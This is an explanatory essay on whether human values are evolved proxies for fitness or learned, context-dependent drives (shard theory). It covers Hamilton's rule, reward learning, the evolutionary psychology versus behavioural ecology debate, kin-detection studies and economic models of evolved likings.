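# Are human values fragments of evolution's goal or learned, context-dependent drives?

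## Natural selection, reward and value

Human values are the things people care about, such as their children, their friends, justice and music. Natural selection shaped the human brain and favours whatever spreads genes, yet very few of these values look like an interest in spreading genes. There are two main accounts of this mismatch. According to the fragment view, values are many evolved proxies for fitness, things that went along with reproductive success in the past and that people now seek in its place. According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, each person learns their values from simple inborn rewards, and those values influence them most in situations like the ones where they learned them.

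Many people enjoy sex and use contraception without finding it repellent, which suggests that their brains don't aim at reproduction. If they did, contraception would defeat the purpose, and people would presumably be repelled by it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay that states the fragment view, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the brain doesn't check whether sex could lead to a child before producing pleasure. Among human ancestors, sex led to children often enough that no such check was needed. Modern contraception prevents conception without removing the pleasure.

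Shard theorists also start from an inborn pleasure, but they focus more on what a person builds on it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile sets off a reward, a brain signal that strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. The person becomes more likely to decide to see the friend or tell the joke next time, and after enough repetitions has a standing inclination towards friendship. Sex would work the same way. People come to care about a particular partner, about closeness and about being wanted because those things were on their minds when the reward came. A conception that they discover weeks later comes too long after the reward to have the same effect. Both accounts therefore predict that people will use contraception, but they differ on where everything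 beyond the bare pleasure comes from.

### An optimiser without a plan

Both accounts treat selection as an optimiser, which loosely means any process that goes through possibilities and keeps the ones that score higher on some measure. Selection does this with no mind or foresight. Organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and inherited variants that cause organisms to leave more offspring become more common. "Evolution did it" is shorthand for many individual cases of this. In another essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky describes the origin of the taste bud as a long list of ancestors who liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, until everyone carried the gene variant.

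Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that selection is differential reproduction caused by differences in design. If a storm kills one of two equally well-built birds, the survivor leaves more chicks, but this difference is not due to selection. Calling a trait an adaptation therefore means claiming that its past advantage over the alternatives helped bring it about. Symons adds, following the biologist Alan Grafen, that fitness is not the number of offspring one individual happens to have.

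Biologists disagree about how well selection optimises. Birch reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that ecologists routinely assume that selection maximises fitness, while most population geneticists doubt it. In the simplest models, with a single gene site, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common a gene is, a population's average fitness rises to a peak. Without those assumptions, this result no longer holds. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two gene sites in which average fitness falls over time. This can happen because offspring inherit a new combination of genes, so a gene that helped the parent may harm the child. In sickle-cell anaemia, for example, one copy of the gene protects against malaria but two copies cause the disease, and the population settles into a stable mixture in which many people lack the best available trait.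 Competition can have a similar effect. Trees that grow tall to escape their neighbours' shade end up in a forest where every tree puts energy into its trunk and bears less fruit.

Birch advises dropping the universal principle and asking, for each trait, whether the conditions for maximisation held. For the dispute over values, this means that "evolution's goal" is a figure of speech for the direction of selection, and that an evolved drive need not have been a very good proxy for fitness even in the environment that produced it.

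### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection depends on more than how many offspring an organism has. A honey bee worker has no offspring and spends her life feeding her mother's larvae, which seems impossible to explain if only personal reproduction counts. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) explained such cases by defining inclusive fitness as an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives.

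Inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate, and Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* works through the calculation for two organisms that help each other. Suppose a bird raises three chicks, one of them only because its sister helped, and it helps the sister raise one extra chick. Its personal fitness is three. Its inclusive fitness leaves out the chick it owes to its sister, which would otherwise be counted for both birds, so two remain. The sister's extra chick is then added, multiplied by how closely the two birds are related. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the total is 2.5.

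Hamilton's rule follows from this way of counting. Selection favours a social behaviour when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the one who acts, b is the benefit to the one who receives, and r is their relatedness. Costs and benefits are changes in the expected number of offspring. Let the recipient be a full sibling, so that r = 0.5, and let the help bring the sibling three extra offspring (b = 3) while the helper loses one (c = 1). Then rb = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, and a gene that disposes its bearers to give such help will spread. For a first cousin, with r = 0.125, the same act yields 0.375 and the gene will not spread. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, and those are exactly the numbers at which the two sides of the rule balance.

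The rule also works against selfishness. In the second part of his paper, Hamilton notes that a gene may fail to spread even though it benefits its bearer, if it greatly harms the bearer's relatives. In the reverse example, an organism gains one offspring through an act that deprives its sibling of three. The balance is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5.

Rubin defines relatedness as the probability that an organism's partner has a trait if the organism has it, minus the probability that the partner has it if the organism lacks it. This differs from the share of DNA that two creatures have in common, which is high even between humans and chimpanzees. For a helping trait, what matters is whether helpers receive help more often than non-helpers do. Siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 however common the trait is, as a simplified case shows. Assume that a sibling has an even chance of holding a copy of the same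 parental gene, and otherwise holds one drawn at random from the population. If a fifth of the population has the helping gene, a helper's sibling has it with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and a non-helper's sibling with probability 0.1. If nine-tenths have it, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45. The difference is 0.5 in both cases.

This arithmetic doesn't require the organism to want anything. Hamilton wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness. An organism can also be altruistic in the biological sense without wanting anything. Rubin's examples include a hybrid cotton plant whose stunted growth leaves room for members of the parent species.

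### Why a trait exists and how it works

It is a mistake to read the evolutionary reason for a trait as the motive of whoever has it, and the mistake is far more tempting with people than with the cotton plant. Biologists call the reason a trait evolved its ultimate explanation and the machinery that produces the behaviour its proximate explanation. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) argue in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* that understanding behaviour properly requires both. In one of their examples, the ultimate explanation for why babies cry is that crying signalled their needs, but the baby itself is cold or hungry and has no concept of signalling.

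Taste gives a case in which the two have come apart. The evolutionary reason for a sweet tooth is that sugar was scarce and ancestors who sought it out left more descendants. The mechanism, as Yudkowsky describes it, is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that makes the eater want more of the same. Today the mechanism leads some people to overeat, which may do their reproductive prospects harm. No part of the sensor refers to descendants, so there is nothing in it to notice that circumstances have changed. (Hence the essay's title: organisms carry out their adaptations and do not pursue fitness.)

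Mace (2024), in *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, divides proximate explanations into mechanism and development over an individual's lifetime, and ultimate explanations into evolutionary history and function. Fragment theorists and shard theorists can agree about the function of sexual pleasure and much of its evolutionary history. They disagree mainly about development, or how an infant with certain inborn reactions becomes an adult who cares about fidelity or fairness. Mace warns that the line between ultimate and proximate explanations sometimes blurs in studies of real human behaviour. Learning is an obvious example, since selection also shaped the mechanisms of learning.

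### Reward, estimate and value

Selection acts over generations and learning acts within a life. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the pair as nested optimisers: a slow outer process, scored by reproduction itself, shapes a fast inner one that learns from much less experience but may go wrong. The usual model of the inner process is reinforcement learning, in which a learner changes what it does in the light of the rewards it receives. A basic textbook rule is

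V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward just received (no longer relatedness), V is the learner's estimate of how much reward to expect, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The arrow means that the result on the right becomes the new V. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

Suppose a child tastes mango for the first time and expects no reward (V = 0). The reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 1, and half of it is added to the estimate, so V rises to 0.5. At the second mango the error is only 0.5, and V rises to 0.75. At the third the error is 0.25, and V rises to 0.875. The error shrinks as V approaches 1. If the fourth mango is rotten and brings no reward, V drops to about 0.44.

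In this example, the reward is a brief event in the child's brain. The estimate is a record of past rewards, and it lasts until new experience changes it. What the child cares about is separate from both, and the equation doesn't determine it. It might be mangoes, the grandmother who peels them, or afternoons at her house.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes reward from what a learner ends up wanting. When someone eats pizza with friends, the first bite releases reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". These thoughts are about friends and a shop rather than reward. Only someone who had been thinking about their own reward circuitry would have thoughts about reward strengthened, and so gradually come to want reward itself. Learning also depends on what happens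 to the learner. Cocaine might produce a very large r, but in someone who never takes it, the rule above never runs, and V for cocaine stays where it started. Such a person may know that the drug would be rewarding and avoid it for the sake of things they already care about.

Applying this argument to people takes some care. Turner later noted that it concerns one family of algorithms, which adjust a learner's actions directly, without a model of the world. Humans do plan with such a model, at least some of the time. He also concedes that most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would probably take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. This counts against the claim that reward only trains people and is never what they are after. His considered view is weaker. He thinks reward is one of the things people value, but usually not the main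 one. He is also unsure how pleasure relates to the prediction error in the brain, so the pizza choice may not be a clean test of reward in his sense.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and, when results are uncertain, the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Unlike reward, a utility function covers outcomes that the agent will never experience. A mother who buys life insurance prefers a future in which her children have money to one in which they don't, although her brain can't receive any reward after she dies. Real people's preferences may not be consistent enough to fit a utility function.

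Humans do not have a utility function whose only term is inclusive fitness, and neither account claims they do. Yudkowsky says creatures with such a utility function would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became a handicap. He adds that nobody could have held inclusive fitness as an explicit goal before the twentieth century, because nobody had the concept. Turner agrees that evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

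### Three questions

With that much agreed, the dispute comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. How much of the content of human values do the genes fix?
2. What form do mature values take?
3. What should someone who wants to specify human values look for?

Everybody accepts that genes fix some of what people want, but not all of it. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander remarks that evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself that he could open the fridge for a slice of Swiss cheese. The hard cases lie in between. Yudkowsky's long list of evolved rewards includes helping siblings, forming alliances, arguing persuasively and discovering important truths. Pope and Turner think the inborn rewards are crude, and that experience has to build a person's concern for truth or loyalty.

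People who agree about what humans value may still disagree about what form those values take. An adult's values might be a single utility function, a set of separate desires that hold in every setting, or influences that depend on the setting, as when someone is generous at a restaurant table and mean to strangers online. Shard theorists favour the third view. The essay *Shard Theory*, which compares the theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience, accepts that context matters. But it objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less dependent on context than Pope and Turner suppose.

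The first two answers suggest different ways to specify human values, meaning to state what people value in a form that another agent could act on. If genes fix most of the content, it would make sense to list evolved drives, using evolutionary history to help complete the list. If people learn most of what they value, that list would describe only what learning starts from. An investigator would also need to know how the brain learns and what a given person has experienced, or else would have to study the adult's values directly.

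## From maximising fitness to executing adaptations, 1964–1992

Hamilton's 1964 papers gave biologists a way to analyse how any behaviour affects the spread of genes, and some soon applied it to people. *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2005) describes how new theories of kinship, cooperation and parenting excited research groups at Oxford, Harvard and elsewhere, in a movement that became known as sociobiology. Many researchers hoped these theories would reveal an order behind the variety of human customs. By the late 1980s, however, they disagreed about what the theory of natural selection predicts for people living now.

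Behavioural ecologists expected people generally to act in ways that raise their fitness in their current circumstances, and they tested this by counting children. Crook and Crook collected records from Tibetans, some of whom lived in marriages of one woman to several husbands, and concluded that such marriages raised fitness in certain local conditions. Napoleon Chagnon reported that Yanomamö men in Amazonia who had killed someone had more children on average than men of the same age who hadn't. Robin Dunbar suggested that different social systems within a species could come from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which leads to different behaviour in different surroundings.

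The anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides thought this was a misreading of Darwin. In their view, his theory predicts that people have psychological mechanisms that raised fitness in the past, whether or not they still do. Researchers who took this approach became known as evolutionary psychologists. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call the disagreement a schism that runs through all of biology, but add that nearly everyone borrowed ideas from both sides.

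### Why the past matters

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argue that present conditions do nothing to explain why people have the adaptations they have. People receive their genes at conception, before they meet any of the conditions they will live in. Those genes became common through selection in earlier generations, which conditions that hadn't yet arisen could not have affected. Selection is still going on, but it can only affect what later generations inherit. If someone's behaviour suits the present, then either this is a coincidence or the present resembles the past in the ways relevant to some evolved mechanism.

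Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, compare behaviour with digestion. Selection gave people teeth, saliva and a stomach, and digestion is what happens when these work on food. Similarly, selection can't produce generosity directly, only brain mechanisms that take in information and generate behaviour. Two people with the same mechanisms may therefore behave differently, for instance if one is strong and has several brothers to rely on while the other is weak and has none.

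A mechanism could spread without working every time. Cosmides and Tooby say that how often it helped, multiplied by the size of the benefit, had to exceed how often it did harm, multiplied by the size of the harm. The relevant frequencies are those of ancestral conditions, and they estimate that humans spent over 99% of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers. Tooby and Cosmides (1989) add in *Adaptation Versus Phylogeny* that agriculture, cities and contraception are too recent to have produced any new complex psychological mechanism.

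An illustration with invented numbers shows how a trait can spread for good reasons and then become harmful. Suppose that sweet food is either nourishing, which adds 1 to the eater's fitness, or harmful, which subtracts 1. In the past it was nourishing with probability 0.9, and today the probability is 0.3. The expected payoff from eating it is then

past: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

today: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

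A payoff of 0.8 would have favoured ancestors who liked sweet food. Their descendants inherit the liking and lose an average of 0.4 per helping, but the food tastes as good to them as it did to their ancestors. Eating it becomes a handicap once the probability falls below 0.5.

The size of the harm also matters. If one sweet food in ten had been poisonous enough to do 10 units of harm, the past payoff would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A liking for sweetness would not have spread, even though nine sweet foods in ten were nourishing.

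The phrase "adaptation-executers", which Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* credits to a 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides, sums up this position. In Yudkowsky's view, people don't work out what would have been best for their ancestors, and much of what they do, such as eating chocolate, had no counterpart among hunter-gatherers. So he thinks it is not quite right to say that people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society.

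### The ancestral environment and mismatch

Evolutionary psychologists call the conditions that shaped a species its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Symons uses the term for the features of the past that a species' mechanisms evolved to deal with, each within its past range of variation, rather than for a particular place such as the African savannah. Two primate species may have evolved side by side in the same trees and still have different ancestral environments, because they dealt with different features of the trees.

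A mismatch occurs when at least one of these features moves outside its old range, even if most of the others have not. Gravity and conditions in the womb are probably much as they always were, and people everywhere grow up with the same basic anatomy, but the supply of sugar has changed a great deal.

Mismatch can also affect whether a mechanism develops at all. Symons reports Margie Profet's proposal that nausea in early pregnancy evolved to keep mothers from eating toxins that would damage the embryo. A few societies reportedly don't have pregnancy sickness, and nearly all of them live mainly on maize. This diet is new in evolutionary terms, and its shortage of the vitamin niacin may prevent the mechanism from developing. Symons regards the matter as unsettled, but if Profet is right, even a mechanism that selection built for a specific purpose depends on conditions during a person's life.

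### Symons against counting children

Symons's favourite evidence for mismatch comes from the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently come across tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which severely harmed their health. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to find wives.

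Anyone who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit in smoking. Symons sees no need to, since no theory predicts that smoking should be adaptive. He finds the case useful because the chemistry of the drugs may reveal something about the brain mechanisms they act on. Similarly, he thinks researchers may learn more about human appetite from fast food than from hunter-gatherer cooking.

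His main objection is that the number of children people have is poor evidence about how selection designed them. Often this evidence is unnecessary. The lens of the eye is plainly built to focus light on the retina, and no comparison of family sizes could overturn that. The evidence can also be misleading. If fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people who never fell ill. A trait may be associated with large families because a third factor causes both, or because of a side effect that it has only today. Surveys of living people also leave out everyone who has died, and an advantage too small for any survey to detect can be decisive over many generations.

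Symons also asks what the behavioural ecologists would have concluded if their results had gone the other way. Chagnon assumed that people imitate successful strategies and pursue what their culture esteems. Symons thinks it a safe bet that Chagnon would have kept this assumption even if Yanomamö killers had turned out to have no more children than other men. The Tibetan study has the same weakness. It also cites landlords, monasteries and taxes among the conditions for marriages with several husbands, but none of these has existed long enough to shape a psychological adaptation.

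Family size is the most obvious problem for the idea that people maximise fitness. Most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could. Symons points out that they know they could have more, because everyone has heard of couples of ordinary means with very large families. Few people envy these couples enough to have as many children themselves.

### The reply from flexible strategies

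Behavioural ecologists replied that people are flexible, and that flexible strategies often track fitness. They did not claim that people consciously try to spread their genes, or that genes fix behaviour in detail. Dunbar's single rule was meant to produce different behaviour in different places. Paul Turke, whose essay Symons was answering, added that consciousness lets people imagine social scenarios and combine information from more specialised mechanisms. He thought this ability evolved to handle the new social conditions that culture keeps creating. Richard Alexander, another biologist on this side, accepted that culture doesn't follow the interests of the genes precisely, but thought that historically it had done so much more closely than anyone might have imagined.

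This reply has considerable merit, and evolutionary psychologists accept part of it. Cosmides and Tooby expect selection to favour strategies that change with a person's size, health or number of siblings. Foraging animals roughly follow the marginal value theorem, a rule for when to leave a patch of food that is running out. Symons quotes Tooby's remark that people can't have behaved *too* badly for their fitness since the invention of agriculture, because there are now so many more of them.

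But a flexible strategy is also a mechanism, and it can respond only to the kinds of information that selection equipped it to use. In the sweet-food illustration, suppose that sweet food is nourishing exactly when the eater is hungry, and that a different kind of eater likes it only then. This eater declines the harmful helpings and scores 0 on them. Its average payoff is 0.9 in the past and 0.3 today, which beats the fixed liking by 0.1 in the past and 0.7 today. Selection could act only on the past advantage of 0.1, so the fixed liking would have won if the machinery for checking hunger had reduced the payoff by more than that.

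Whether a behaviour is flexible in the right way therefore depends on how much that flexibility benefited our ancestors. Tooby and Cosmides similarly argue that people have to sort a new situation into an evolved category before they can consciously plan how to deal with it, and they think emotions do much of this sorting. The behavioural ecologists were right that behaviour often tracks fitness, but this doesn't show that people pursue fitness. Symons compares Dunbar's rule to a chess program whose only instruction is "win".

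### How people recognise their siblings

If people execute adaptations, researchers should be able to identify a cue that some mechanism responds to and show that people's feelings follow it. The most thorough attempt concerns siblings. Hamilton's rule favours helping relatives, and the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Ancestors who could tell their siblings from other children would therefore have been better able to direct help to relatives and avoid inbreeding, but nobody can observe genetic relatedness directly.

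Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain estimates relatedness from two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who among hunter-gatherers was almost certainly a sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, since the younger ones weren't born yet when the older ones were babies. Younger siblings have to rely on the second cue, which is how long the two lived together while growing up. According to the proposal, the brain combines the cues into a single estimate for each familiar person, and a higher estimate makes someone more willing to help that person and more averse to sex with them.

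Lieberman and colleagues argue that genes must specify these cues, because a child would already have to know who its relatives are to learn from experience which cues go with relatedness. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, add that what adults tell a child is an unreliable guide, since an "aunt" may be an uncle's wife. Parents also have interests of their own. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection should lead her to encourage them to treat each other equally, even though her son is only half as closely related to a half-sister as to a full brother.

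To test the proposal, Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people, most of them young adults, about their families. To measure altruism, they asked 154 people about 287 siblings, including how many favours they had done each one in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. To measure sexual aversion, they had people rate or rank how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling of the opposite sex. Nearly all the women gave the highest ratings, so the analysis of ratings used only the men. As a less direct measure, people ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they didn't know.

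The table shows the correlation between years of living together and each measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Did not see mother care for the newborn sibling | Saw mother care for the newborn sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
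| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years of living with a sibling mattered only for people without the maternal cue. They were less altruistic on average than people who had the cue, and reached a similar level only after roughly 14 to 18 years of living together.

The simpler explanation that people grow fond of whoever they live with might account for younger siblings' altruism, but it doesn't explain why the same years together increased sexual disgust or made no difference to older siblings. Living with a sibling was also not associated with being more generous in general. The moral judgements are weaker evidence than the rest, because they came from only 74 people and the difference between the two groups was not clearly more than chance.

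Lieberman and colleagues counted the maternal cue as present if a participant had lived with a sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. They did not observe any mothers with babies, and their measure includes a belief about relatedness. They tested whether either half of the measure could predict altruism alone, and found that the combination predicted it and neither half added any predictive power. They acknowledge that another cue that closely accompanies these two could still be responsible.

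### When beliefs and cues disagree

Step-siblings and adoptive siblings provide a better test, because people may have lived with them for years while knowing that they aren't blood relatives. People who had lived longer with an older step- or adoptive sibling tended to be more altruistic towards that sibling (a correlation of 0.38) and more disgusted at the thought of sexual contact with them (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that when the cue of living together conflicts with people's beliefs about who their relatives are, the cue prevails.

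This conclusion is too strong. The first correlation comes from 22 pairs of siblings and the second from 16. They show that time together still matters among people who all believe they are unrelated, but they don't show that belief has no effect. In the larger sample of younger siblings, belief had no detectable effect on the three measures of aversion after controlling for years together. But it did predict altruism (a correlation of 0.29), and years together then had only a marginal effect (0.12). The evidence that feelings follow the cue regardless of belief is therefore fairly good for sexual aversion and mixed for altruism.

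### Later replications and failures

The effects on altruism have held up well. Sznycer and colleagues, including Lieberman, ran six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and both cues predicted altruism again. Seeing one's father with a newborn had no effect. *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, 2021) used a large population survey in Finland and found that both cues were associated with more contact, closeness and help between adult siblings. Tanskanen and Danielsbacka found in a German survey that adults had better relationships with half-siblings they had lived with as children.

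The evidence on sexual aversion is more mixed. Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment that recorded women's facial muscle activity while they imagined sexual acts with a brother. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed a stronger disgust response, and the maternal cue made the same difference as in the original study. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the reverse of the expected pattern in a sample of women. Years living with a sister affected their disgust and moral judgement, while years living with a brother did not. The sample was small, and some of the stories the women judged may have involved an actual brother or sister, so this result is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

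The best-known evidence about aversion is older and concerns unrelated children. Children in Israeli kibbutzim grew up in communal peer groups and later rarely married within their group. In Taiwan, some families adopted an infant girl as a future wife for their son, and these couples had fewer children and divorced more often. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck had proposed in 1891 that growing up together causes sexual aversion, and most researchers think these cases support him, although he still has critics.

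Researchers are less sure when the aversion forms. One influential claim put the sensitive period in the first six years, but *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that this depended on 14 marriages within kibbutz peer groups. Eight of the couples had joined the same group after the age of six, and twelve after the age of three, so the data could equally suggest a period that ends at three. The aversion can also fail. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

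### From a cue to a value

Even with these gaps, kin detection is the best developed case of a proxy that shapes a value. Sweetness as a proxy for nourishment produced only a liking for sweet things, while the results of kin detection include devotion to a particular brother and a moral conviction about what strangers may do. Lieberman and colleagues also describe each step from proxy to value: two cues, an estimate that combines them, and separate effects on helping, desire and moral judgement. Their account predicts where the mechanism will go wrong, and the kibbutz and Taiwanese cases fit that prediction.

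If this account is right, the value is only partly innate. Genes specify which cues count and what feelings follow, but experience determines whom the feelings are about. A woman may love an adopted brother as a brother, and recoil from the idea of marrying him, even though she knows they aren't related.

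## Why selection produced many drives instead of one goal, 2001–2011

People have separate feelings about siblings, food, sex and status, and it isn't obvious why selection produced these instead of a single desire for fitness. A creature that wanted only fitness, and was clever enough to pursue it, would seem likely to leave more descendants than one with many other desires. For example, a woman with only that goal who knew her brother was adopted could work out from Hamilton's rule that her genes gain nothing when she helps him, and stop helping.

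*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) attributes our many drives to the order in which brains acquired their abilities. Around the same time, economists and computer scientists modeled the problem formally by specifying an agent's limits and working out which desires would maximize its fitness. In both accounts, limited animals need proxies for fitness, but the accounts differ on whether those proxies are a clumsy compromise or a good design.

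### The Godshatter argument

Yudkowsky accepts that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle. If it knew that starving would keep it from reproducing, it would have a reason to eat even without a drive to do so, which answers the objection people sometimes raise that it would starve. It could also explore widely without a separate drive for curiosity, because it could know that investigating only when it saw a specific use for the answer would miss many valuable discoveries. It wouldn't want to live once it stopped being useful for spreading its genes, so a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she took more from the family than she contributed, and then kill herself.

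An animal that set out to maximise its fitness would need a great deal of knowledge to do well. Biologists have only recently come to understand many causes of reproductive success, such as helping others who will return the favour. Genes could in principle supply this knowledge, so that the animal was born with a concept of inclusive fitness and a set of strategies for increasing it.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why selection didn't produce a single goal begins with timing. Animals learned from reward for millions of years before human ancestors could reason abstractly about distant consequences. Reproductive success comes too late to serve as the reward. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn may store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. By then it has done thousands of other things and can't tell that the autumn meal contributed. A pleasant taste, however,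 comes within seconds of eating. Selection therefore favoured rewards for events that closely followed behaviour and were correlated with reproduction in the long run.

Human ancestors already had these rewards when they began to plan, and they used planning to get more of them. This required a fairly small change to the brain. To produce a pure fitness-seeker, selection would have had to replace the whole system of rewards with explicit knowledge of what each was for. Selection works through small changes, each of which has to survive in the animals that carry it. An animal that lost its pleasure in food and gained only a faint interest in descendants would probably starve before later mutations could complete the design.

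The essay gives no evidence about when planning evolved, but its argument depends only on reward learning having come first. The essay also gives learning a larger role than its list of evolved desires might suggest. Genes make fatty food rewarding, but the animal has to learn which prey tastes best. The list is the least developed part, because Yudkowsky doesn't explain how genes could build a detector for important truths the way they build a taste receptor that detects sugar.

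He gives two reasons why selection for fitness produced many desires instead of one. The main reason is that evolution is stupid, and the other is that the first brains could use only short-term desires. The two can be considered separately, because one can ask what even a very competent designer would do with a limited brain.

### Likings that correct mistakes

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) treat this as a problem in economics. Their agent makes a single decision, such as whether to eat nearby food. It succeeds with probability p if it eats and q if it declines, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent doesn't know p or q, but it receives a signal about each, such as signs of a rival near the food or of a coming drought. It has to turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, however reliable each is.

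The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and y from eating, whatever happens afterwards. If y is zero, it eats only as a means to success. If y is positive, it also likes food for its own sake. Selection favours whichever value of y makes success most likely.

Let δ be the agent's estimate of p − q, which is how much it thinks eating would improve its chances. It eats whenever

y + δ > 0

With a liking of 0.2, for example, it eats unless it thinks that eating would lower its chances by 0.2 or more. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y satisfies

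E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The left-hand side is the average true gain from eating when the agent can't decide. If that gain is zero when the agent has no liking for food, then y = 0 is best, and an agent that cares only about success does as well as any other. If the agent's estimates are wrong in those cases, a liking or dislike for food can offset the error.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is random noise between 0 and 1. On average the agent therefore believes that going without food works half the time, which is too optimistic. When its two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2 while q is still 1/3, so eating is better by 1/6. More generally,

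average true gain = 1/6 + δ/2

Replacing δ with −y and setting the gain to zero gives y = 1/3. Samuelson and Swinkels don't report the resulting success rates, but their example implies that the agent succeeds 50% of the time without the liking and 52.5% with it.

Correcting the agent's beliefs would do more good, but selection can adjust likings much more easily. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour those whose choices turn out best, however complicated the reasons. It would be far harder for trial and error to produce a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, would fill a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. Their paper supports Yudkowsky's claim about what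 selection can and can't easily change.

### Which acts get a liking of their own

In this model, the ideal strength of an agent's liking for an act depends on how the agent misjudges that act, and an important act may need no liking at all. Courtship leads to offspring, but an agent that likes sex and knows how to obtain it will court even if it doesn't like courtship. Because people like sex, Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits. Those benefits would be hard to learn from experience because, by one estimate they cite, a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

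Only mistakes that change a decision matter. Suppose that when an agent estimates the gain from an act as δ, the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. An agent that expects a gain of 0.6 is too optimistic, because the true gain is 0.4, but it is right to go ahead. An agent that expects a loss of 0.1 wrongly refuses, because the true gain is 0.05. The best liking for the act is 0.2, because the average true gain is positive whenever δ is above −0.2. This holds even if the agent overrates the act most of the time. If its estimates carry less information, so that the gain is 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best liking rises to 1 and the agent always goes ahead. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can hold off for a few seconds, but they are unlikely to have reliable information that waiting longer is a good idea, and the urge soon becomes overwhelming.

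Their comparison of snakes and mushrooms shows that the need for an inborn reaction depends on what an individual can learn. In a swamp with poisonous snakes, each crossing might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise pass without any warning of the danger. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe has a 63% chance of having died after 1,000 crossings. A poisonous mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and make the rest ill. Eating it once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but nearly everyone survives and avoids that mushroom afterwards. An inborn fear is therefore more useful for snakes, which may be why many people fear a snake even after hearing that it is harmless.

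Samuelson and Swinkels also cite a 2001 paper by the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that individuals have too few descendants to learn much from their own fitness. Someone who ate a hundred different foods and raised three children couldn't tell from the children which foods had helped. Rewards for particular nutrients give far more feedback.

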